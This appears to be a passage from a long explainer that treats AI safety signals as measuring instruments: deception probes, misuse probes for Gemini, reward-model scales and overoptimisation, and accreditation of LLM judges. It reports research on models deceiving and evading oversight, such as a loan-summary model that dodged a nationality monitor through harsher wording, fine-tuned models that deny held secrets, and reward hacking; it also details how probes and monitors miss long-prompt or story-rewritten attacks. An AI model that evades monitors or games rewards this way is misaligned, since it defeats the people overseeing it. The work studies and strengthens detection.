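The developer finds the weights by running labelled examples through the model, recording the vectors, and adjusting w and b until the two labels get clearly different scores. For deception, many researchers start from a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a deceptive person in another. In both runs, the developer inserts the same simple statement as the model's reply, such as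 one about the blue whale, and discards the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out true. Training then finds the weights that best tell the two instructions apart. Finally, the developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of ordinary conversations.

A trained probe computes its score directly from the activations of the model it monitors. The same activations always give the same score, and no second model has to interpret a rubric. Human judgment enters earlier, when people choose the training examples.

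### The missing equation

A linear probe measures very accurately how far the activations extend in the direction set by its weights. A safety team cares about that number only if deception is what changes it. Mari and colleagues separate these two matters with a pair of equations. The first, X = f\*(Y, Z), gives the indication X from the property Y, and the second, Y = f(X, Z), inverts the first to give the property from the indication. For the brewer's coil, physicists worked out the first equation and technicians invert it.

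Training a probe yields only a substitute for the second equation. The algorithm finds weights that predict the labels from the activations, without any model of how deception would produce those activations. Researchers know almost nothing about f\* for a deception probe. They can't say which computations turn an intention to mislead into a pattern of activations, or whether the pattern is the same for a forged invoice as for a false alibi. Without f\*, they also can't make a reliable list of the other influences in Z.

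The calibration points are also doubtful, because the standard recipe involves no actual deception. The model has not yet written the reply, and the label records only which instruction it received. This is like calibrating a thermometer in two baths of unknown temperature and marking one "hot" because a customer ordered hot water.

### A production probe and the length of a prompt

The averaging step between property and score is easy to understand. The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging explains the difference. If 100 tokens of an attack contribute 4 each and 99,900 tokens of harmless code contribute −2 each, the average is −1.99,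 almost the same as the −2 for the code alone.

Kramár and colleagues changed the formula. The probe they selected first passes the activations through a small neural network, then computes a weighted average in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. The correction worked outside the training conditions because the effect of length followed from known arithmetic. Engineers correct for influence quantities in much the same way.

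Other influences are harder to correct because nobody has worked out how they act. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks, but running a language model on every request costs more than 10,000 times as much as running the probe. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the remaining 8% or so of requests gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

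A probe can detect requests for help with an attack without measuring a state of the model. Whether a request asks for such help is a fact about the request, which security experts can label by reading it. The probe uses the activations as a convenient summary of the text. A deception probe is different because its labels concern what the model believes and intends, which no expert can determine by reading the text.

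### Deception, or something that goes with it

Researchers trained some early probes for truth on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and these were over 80% accurate on common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not", even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original data.

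A larger test of this kind appeared in September 2026. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted as a lie anything that contradicted the model's consistent answer as an assistant. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing, for Llama 3.3 70B:

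| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard honest/deceptive recipe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Probe on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on paired true and false replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

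In the first column, a probe could succeed just by recognising the flat-earther's prompt. The second column removes that clue. The third compares pairs of answers such as "(13)" and "[11]", given in response to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The three older probes nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful, so their scores depended heavily on whether the model was following instructions.

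The new probe's training included added examples in which the instructions require a wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect score in the last column is expected because the training targeted that confusion. The second column is better evidence because the probe had trained only on cities, translations and chemical symbols. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more confounders. On the model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confounders almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters.

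The wording of the training instructions also strongly affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard wording scored 0.37, worse than guessing, while a wording about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.70. Choosing the best wording for each of ten datasets raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.80, though part of that gain comes from choosing after seeing the results. They conclude that deception comes in several kinds that need separate probes. If so, the first problem is that "deception", like "the temperature of the tank", defines the measurand too loosely.

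### Why nobody has the right examples

Testing a deception probe properly requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

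Much deceptive behaviour is not strategic. A stick insect fools predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries look the same either way. Telling which happened would require varying the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

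Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When asked separately, most of the models in the study rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts collected from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have suggested the idea of fiction to the models. Even so, it is at least doubtful that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to fool anyone.

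In another test, the model gets a multiple-choice question about viruses, along with a statement that the right answer will help the user build a bioweapon, and a wrong answer counts as a lie. But Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then stated that the choice was deliberate, which is unlikely to deceive the user. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check a version of this test. It disputed the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, so some of the supposed lies may have been true.

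A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Anyone who knows who made Gemini would label its later claims to be Qwen as lies. Gemini kept the Qwen identity under questioning, but it nearly always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. It also dropped the Qwen identity if the original prompt had said "pretend". Smith and colleagues infer that the plain prompt changed Gemini's belief, so its claims to be Qwen would be honest but mistaken.

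### Five ways around the problem

Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, rather than for deceptive intent. Such statements are easier to produce, and a strategic liar has to be able to make them. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and whether a line spoken in a role counts as a falsehood.

Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But every positive example then contains a written plan, so the test can't show whether the probe detects deception or only written plans. A more capable model might also not write its plan down.

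Fine-tuning a model to lie trains its actions and may instil only a reflex, although it seems to give researchers more control. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training the model on invented documents, but they must then check that the model holds that belief. They can't check by asking the model if they have also trained it to deny the belief.

Agents working on real tasks offer better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But apparent deceit in these settings also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all. The remaining option is to train the probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could show that this had worked, since simple lies may not be commutable with strategic ones, though they don't claim that it will fail.

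Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, have since combined written reasoning with fine-tuning. They trained 13 models to hold a secret, act on it and deny it. One model's secret was that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew her gender, then claimed not to. The researchers kept only cases where the belief appeared in the reasoning, and showed that for some of the models the secret also affected new kinds of task.

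The standard probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.85 on lies that a prompt instructed models to tell. On the trained secrets it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the choice of test cases favoured it because every lie came with a readable confession. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity, because researchers must already have detected a lie by some method to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The lies that are hardest to detect therefore never enter the test.

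### What would count as a belief

All these difficulties come back to belief, and philosophers disagree about where to look for it. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth and set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** If "Paris is in France" comes out true, "Paris is not in France" comes out false, and rewording a sentence changes nothing.
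- **Uniformity.** One way of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation when it works out what to write.

The probes that failed on sentences containing "not" were accurate on their own data but incoherent. It is also somewhat doubtful that models represent truth uniformly, because earlier work found that truth seemed to lie in different directions for affirmed and negated sentences, even when both were about cities.

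Whether the model uses the state comes closest to the fifth condition. To test this, a researcher can edit the activations so that a truth such as "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the advice gets worse, the model was probably relying on what the probe had found. Such edits have had discouraging results for at least one kind of probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a model was about to make something up, but that steering the activations did not correct the error in any of the seven models tested. This gives no evidence that the models use what the probes read, though it doesn't prove that they ignore it, because the edits may have been too crude.

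Smith and colleagues take a different view, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. An internal representation might be sufficient for this but is not necessary. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The pattern is real and an opponent can exploit it, yet the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. If deception in some future model worked this way, the model could regularly deceive people without having a common internal state for a probe to detect.

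Dennett's approach also requires more evidence than current models provide. An observer can infer what an animal believes by guessing what it wants and watching what it does, but a chatbot's wants are unclear and all it does is produce more words.

### How thermometers managed without a standard

A lack of examples whose labels are certain doesn't necessarily prevent a probe from measuring a state, because thermometry began without known temperatures. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To learn how mercury expands with temperature, one has to plot its volume against known temperatures, which requires a thermometer that already works.

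People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They trusted early instruments, called thermoscopes, because these agreed well enough with that sensation. Thermoscopes had no numbers, so they could show only that one thing was warmer than another. People then used them to correct the sensation itself. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives one reading.

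A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, and these also took work to establish. One eighteenth-century thermometer has two marks for boiling water, one where it begins to boil and one where it boils vehemently. A Royal Society committee eventually recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, because its temperature was much steadier than the water's.

Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, reasoned that the mixture must be at 50 degrees, and found that the mercury thermometer's reading was closest. But he had assumed that a given amount of heat warms water equally at every temperature, and he could not check this without a thermometer he already knew to be accurate.

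In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that didn't depend on any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, then all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed even when the air in them had different densities, so Regnault adopted air thermometers. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one correct, since all thermometers of a type can share an error. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later used a theory to define temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people adopt an imperfect standard, build on it, and use the result to correct the standard.

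### Whether probes can follow

Present probes are more like thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature without a scale, than thermometers. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe scored a function with a security flaw above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs. The model's written verdicts were right about both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs, because it usually gave both the same verdict. So the activations held some information that the written verdicts lacked, but the probe could only compare functions because it had no calibrated threshold for judging one alone.

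Even a probe that ranks cases very well can have an unreliable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had a 0.979 probability of ranking a falsified case above an honest one. It caught 56.8% of falsified cases with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe also had no direct contact with the model that did the work, because it read the activations of a second model replaying that work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies in one role-play test at 1% false alarms. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the work and got 86.7%. Cooney and colleagues traced the higher figure to the released code, which set the threshold on single tokens instead of whole replies, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

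An optimist can say that probes are being refined. Von Klinski and colleagues identified obedience as an influence on probes and built one that resists it, much as the Royal Society's committee switched from water to steam. Regnault's test also applies, since probes trained with different wordings should agree. They clearly fail it at the moment, as mercury thermometers did. AI researchers can also do things that Regnault could not, such as resetting a model to exactly the same state and editing a single activation. Some tests don't need labelled lies. Smith and colleagues suggest using games in which lying well helps a player win. If two equal players each win half the time, and giving one of them a lie detector raises that player's share of wins, the detector is picking up something useful.

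Sceptics have good answers to much of this. Water boils the same way in London and Paris, but every new model has its own activations and needs a newly trained probe, so each release resembles a new thermometric fluid. Thermometry also started from undisputed cases, since anyone can tell ice from boiling water, whereas Smith and colleagues doubt that current models provide clear cases of strategic deception. Unlike water, a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a developer who trains a model against a probe may change the activations that the probe reads. Finally, iteration converges only if there is one quantity to converge on. This last worry is less serious than it sounds, because scientists once confused heat with temperature and made progress by separating them. Natarajan and colleagues' distinction between several kinds of deception could turn out to be a similar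 advance.

The sceptics' case is strong for strategic deception but much weaker for known falsehoods about settled facts. If a model consistently names the right capital when it has no reason to lie, and the wrong one when told to lie, hardly anyone will dispute which answer it takes to be true. Such cases could serve as fixed points for calibrating probes, as ice and steam did for thermometers. A team that starts there can require probes trained on different wordings to agree, first on capitals and then on harder questions, and can treat every disagreement as a sign of an undiscovered influence on the probes.

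## Reward scores as a scale and as a training target

Reward models have no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, which set the zero and the size of a degree on the Celsius scale. Reward models learn from comparisons, each of which shows only which of two responses to a prompt the labeller preferred. The scores come from a statistical model of how people choose.

### From choices to scores

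*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If A scores 12 and B scores 11, it is also 73%. This formula is the Rasch model from educational testing, with a second response in place of the test question. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 2 points means odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

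To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the penalty, so the training data can't determine the level of the scores.

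### What the numbers license

Stevens, the psychologist with the permissive definition of measurement, distinguished four types of scale by the comparisons each one supports. The draft ISO/IEC vocabulary has separate entries for roughly the same four types.

| Scale | Meaningful comparisons | Example | Use of reward scores that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | blood group | none |
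| Ordinal | order | stage of a cancer | picking the best of several responses to one prompt |
| Interval | order and differences | temperature in °C | rewarding a response by how far it exceeds the average for its prompt |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | mass | calling one response twice as good as another |

A team that only picks the best response to each prompt needs a reliable ranking and can ignore the numbers. Training usually also relies on the differences between scores, so the scale must meet stricter requirements.

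If the Bradley-Terry model fits, scores on the same prompt form an interval scale, whose zero is a convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted every reward model's scores so that the untrained model's responses averaged 0, but another team could choose a different zero. A filter that blocks responses scoring below 0 therefore depends on that choice. Ratios between scores are also meaningless, because adding 10 to every score turns 2 and 1 into 12 and 11 without changing the difference between them.

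Even the equal spacing depends on the logistic curve. An older model, by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, uses the normal curve instead. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The logistic curve predicts that 88% will prefer A to C and the normal curve predicts 89%, so it would take thousands of labels to tell which curve fits better. The curves disagree more about large gaps. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference on the logistic curve, and 3.8 times as large on the normal one.

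A wide score gap also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) writes the model with the difference divided by a noise scale, which is larger when labellers choose less consistently. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a typing error to the same reply with one. If 99% do, the gap is 4.6 points, even though the improvement is trivial. Two very different replies, one excellent for experts and the other for beginners, may split the labellers evenly and so have a gap of zero.

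### Scores on different prompts

Suppose a reward model scores two poems at 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question at 2 and 0. Adding 10 to both tax scores doesn't change the predicted probability that one tax answer is preferred to the other, so the training penalty stays the same. But the worse tax answer now scores 10, above the better poem's 3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that any shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry penalty and every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

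Scores share a scale only if comparisons link them, directly or through other items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. It concludes that the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a code sample's.

Two models' average scores can be safely compared if both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt's unknown shift cancels in the difference. The shifts may not cancel if one model answered mostly requests for poems and the other mostly tax questions.

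In practice, reward scores still carry some information when compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30% of responses with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selections worse for all six models, including the three trained only on comparisons, so the score differences between prompts were useful. One explanation is that the same network scores the responses to every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt carries over to others.

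Nobody had calibrated this by-product, however, and it proved fragile. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset. Accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt also didn't reliably predict how well a model selected responses across prompts. In a separate experiment with small models, the version with the highest accuracy within prompts selected worse responses across prompts than a version also trained on each prompt's average rating.

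### Whose choices the score describes

When the model fits, a reward score describes how a particular group of labellers chose under particular instructions. Developers often call the score "helpfulness", but helpfulness is only one of the things that could influence those choices.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate quality from the labellers' attention and habits. It writes the log-odds of choosing A as

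log-odds = attention × (quality of A − quality of B) + default

where the default is a habit such as picking the longer reply. Suppose 73% of labellers choose A, so the log-odds are 1. A may be better by 1 unit, with full attention and no default. It may be better by 2 units, with labellers paying half as much attention. Or the replies may be equally good and A may simply be longer. More comparisons of the same kind would make the 73% more precise without showing which explanation is right.

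Combining labellers with different preferences causes another problem. Suppose 60% of users find a blunt reply slightly better than a careful one, a gain of 1 unit each, while the other 40% find it much worse, a loss of 10 units each. The blunt reply leaves users worse off by an average of 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But if each person picks the reply they like better, it wins 60% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training scores it 0.4 points higher. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that if preferences depend on something the reward model can't observe, and training draws pairs uniformly, the scores rank responses by their average probability of winning instead of their expected value to users. This is a serious weakness for safety because a reply that badly harms a few people can win most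 of its comparisons.

### How well the model fits

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, people might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone.

Milder failures are also possible. If 70% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry predicts that 78% prefer A to C, because the log-odds add up. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker requirement, that the share preferring A to C be at least as large as the larger of the other two, here 70%. Language models' choices violated this kind of requirement in nearly all combinations of model and dataset, by more than sampling noise could explain. This matters because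 developers often use language models to supply preference labels.

A trained reward model can also depart from the labellers' choices. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner and scored several answers with a popular reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, got −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, slightly less than the −18.8 given to a player who had won nothing that year. Read literally, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers means that labellers would prefer Djokovic's name by odds of about 66 million to one. Labellers may prefer his name because he is more famous, but hardly by that much.

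Viswanathan and colleagues note that the best reward models agree with human choices on 94% of the pairs in RewardBench, a public test set. Such tests mostly assume that one response in each pair is better. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores correlated much less with human ratings when responses were of similar quality, and that agreement also weakened when the raters disagreed with each other.

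Reward models disagree with each other too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten copies of a reward model trained in the same way on the same data. Their scores for a given response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of more than 2 points. Part of this variance may be harmless, since each copy has its own arbitrary zero. It is fairer to compare the difference between two responses' scores, or just which response scores higher. In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), two larger reward models from one developer ranked 91.4% of 444 pairs in the same order.

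Some evidence supports the interval reading. *WildReward* (2026) reports that the reward model picked the right response more often when the gap between the two scores was wider. The model's training method differs from Bradley-Terry, and its score gaps had to be rescaled before they could serve as probabilities. So a score gap can be a useful sign of confidence, but a team has to check that for each reward model.

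### When the score becomes the target

Metrologists allow for instruments that disturb what they measure, but they normally assume that the object being measured, such as the brewer's water, does not adjust itself to produce a particular reading. Suppose the brewer pays an apprentice a bonus whenever the thermometer shows 20 °C. The apprentice can earn it by heating the tank or by warming the bulb in his hand. The thermometer would still pass a laboratory calibration, but its readings would no longer be good evidence of the water's temperature.

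In the equation X = f\*(Y, Z), X is the reward score, Y is quality and Z is everything else that affects the score. Training a model to raise X reinforces any behaviour that raises it, whether through Y or Z, and so steers the model towards conditions in which the score is too high. Gao and colleagues quote the general principle, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A signal can also fail in new conditions without any optimisation, as safety judges did outside their test sets.

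In the simplest case, a reward score is quality plus random noise. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. The score therefore exaggerates improvements, but quality still rises with it. Quality can fall even as the score rises when training pushes responses outside the range that the labellers saw. For example, if longer answers were better in the labellers' comparisons, the reward model may also favour answers that run on for pages.

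Measuring the effect with people would have needed a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. Its scores counted as the truth, and it labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised against the small models in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For the second method, the true score followed

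R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is how far the selected responses have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when there are about 1,400 responses to choose from and falls to 1.16 when there are 60,000, although the small model's score for the chosen response keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, but the curve had a different form. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline.

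*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found curves similar to those from 2022 for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so overoptimization still occurs without an explicit score.

Recent work suggests that training on a reward score need not make quality collapse, but the score can still rise more than quality does. Wang and colleagues trained small language models with a standard penalty for moving far from the starting model. Quality, as scored by two larger reward models, levelled off instead of falling. But 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score was not matched by a gain in quality. A developer who watched only that score would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.9.

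Two of Wang and colleagues' reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%, but training with them produced opposite faults. When asked about studies, laws and companies that did not exist, models trained with one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained with the other invented details much less often but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the result shows that equally accurate reward models can have very different effects as training targets.

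Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain in quality grows slowly with the number of labelled comparisons, M, roughly as √(ln M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Their theory also indicates how far to optimise with a given number of labels, a little like the temperature range printed on a thermometer. They too used a large reward model in place of people.

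### Recalibrating during training

A developer can recalibrate a reward model during training, much as laboratories recalibrate instruments that drift. After some training, people label the model's new responses, the developer retrains the reward model on those labels, and training continues. Responses that exploit a fault in the reward model then appear in the labelled data, where labellers can mark them down.

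Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit of retraining. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total amount of training into k rounds adds an amount proportional to ln k to the true score. Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to sixteen. Retraining would not remove the part of the problem caused by selecting lucky noise.

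Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, again with a larger reward model supplying the labels. The gap between score and quality shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and restarting each round from the original model was safest. Models that had already learned to exploit the score were hard to repair, whereas drift in an ordinary instrument does not damage the object it measures.

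Wang and colleagues tested a more continuous correction. During training, they audited a random share of responses, replaced the reward model's score with the quality score, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the response by a wide margin. Auditing 20% of responses with a small penalty produced models that beat the starting model in 71.4% of comparisons. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%, barely better than the 66.6% without audits. Frequent audits with small penalties therefore seem worthwhile.

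Recalibration makes the reward score a better target, but it does not change the labels. If labellers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model learns that preference in every round. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this mismatch between labels and what people want. The retraining experiments described here also leave it out, because they treat the larger reward model's outputs as correct.

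### Keeping some signals out of training

A developer can also reserve a signal for evaluation and never use it in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgments. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their audit experiment. They no longer considered the quality score a neutral evaluator once it fed into training, so they used separate LLM judges to compare the final models.

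A reserved signal is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training score. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may overrate the same long, confident answers, and training against the first would then raise both models' scores. Human labels collected under the old instructions could have the same fault.

Developers can also turn a reserved signal into a target by using it to make choices. If a team trains ten models and releases the one with the best held-out score, it has selected for that score. The best-of-n formula gives a d of about 1.2 for choosing among 10 candidates, compared with 2.4 for choosing among 1,000. An occasional choice between finished models therefore applies little pressure, but a team that adjusts its training every week until the held-out score improves applies much more, even though it never feeds the score to an algorithm.

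A safety team can treat its held-out labels like a laboratory's reference standard, using them sparingly, recording each use and collecting new ones once they have influenced many decisions. The team can then use the labels to estimate how much of a rise in the reward score reflects real improvement. The score itself remains an untrustworthy reading, since training continues to push it upwards.

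## How to validate a signal that remains a judgment

Held-out labels still record somebody's judgment, however carefully a team guards them. Laboratories report judgments too. Suppose a laboratory finds the banned drug clenbuterol in an athlete's urine, and the testing authority asks how to interpret the result. Farmers in some countries give clenbuterol to livestock, so the laboratory may reply that the athlete could have eaten contaminated meat and that the authority should investigate. The laboratory can give this opinion under its accreditation, as it can the test result.

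### What a laboratory owes for an opinion

An example comes from European Accreditation's *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), a guide for the bodies that accredit Europe's laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, lets them report opinions and interpretations on certain conditions. Only staff authorised by the laboratory may release an opinion, and the laboratory must document the basis for it. The opinion must be based on results from the item tested, and the report must clearly identify it as an opinion. If staff give an opinion in conversation, the laboratory keeps a record of what they said.

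These conditions apply fairly well to an LLM judge. An operator can authorise one model version, with a particular prompt, to grade one kind of material. Authorisation to grade politeness does not cover weapons advice, and updating the model ends the authorisation until someone repeats the checks. A named employee should be responsible for the decision to authorise the judge.

The documented basis for a verdict would include the judge's prompt, the full transcript it read, its raw output, and the validation results that justified using it. The judge's written reasons belong in the file but can't replace the rest, because they are more output from the same model and may not reflect what produced the verdict. The operator should also keep any follow-up questions someone asks the judge.

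An opinion also covers only the item tested. In one of European Accreditation's examples, a laboratory that has tested one tin of paint must refuse to give an opinion on other tins, because it knows nothing about how the factory made them. A judge's verdict on one model's transcripts likewise doesn't cover the model's successor. To mark the verdict as an opinion, a dashboard could show "judged harmful under rubric 4" instead of "harm: 0.93".

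European Accreditation also expects a laboratory to show that its qualified staff reach consistent opinions from the same results. An operator can test AI judges in the same way by giving several authorised judges the same transcripts. The British accreditation body UKAS (2022) also considers impartiality, including whether forensic staff are related to offenders. A judge that grades answers from its own model family raises a similar concern.

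UKAS assesses the process behind opinions without endorsing the opinions themselves. It won't accredit opinions as a separate activity, because they must be based on test results. An LLM judge often has no test result to build on, because it goes straight from a text to a verdict. A safety team could partly address this by separating what a log records, such as an agent deleting a file, from the judge's view that the deletion was sabotage. UKAS makes a similar distinction with fingerprints, requiring accreditation for opinions to compare prints but not to enhance them.

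### Testing the experts

A laboratory could follow all these rules and still give bad opinions. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people sometimes called fingerprint identification "infallible", or claimed that experienced examiners who applied the method properly had a "zero error rate". After a critical 2009 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, researchers increasingly tested such claims by giving examiners pairs of prints of known origin and counting their mistakes, without asking how they reached their answers.

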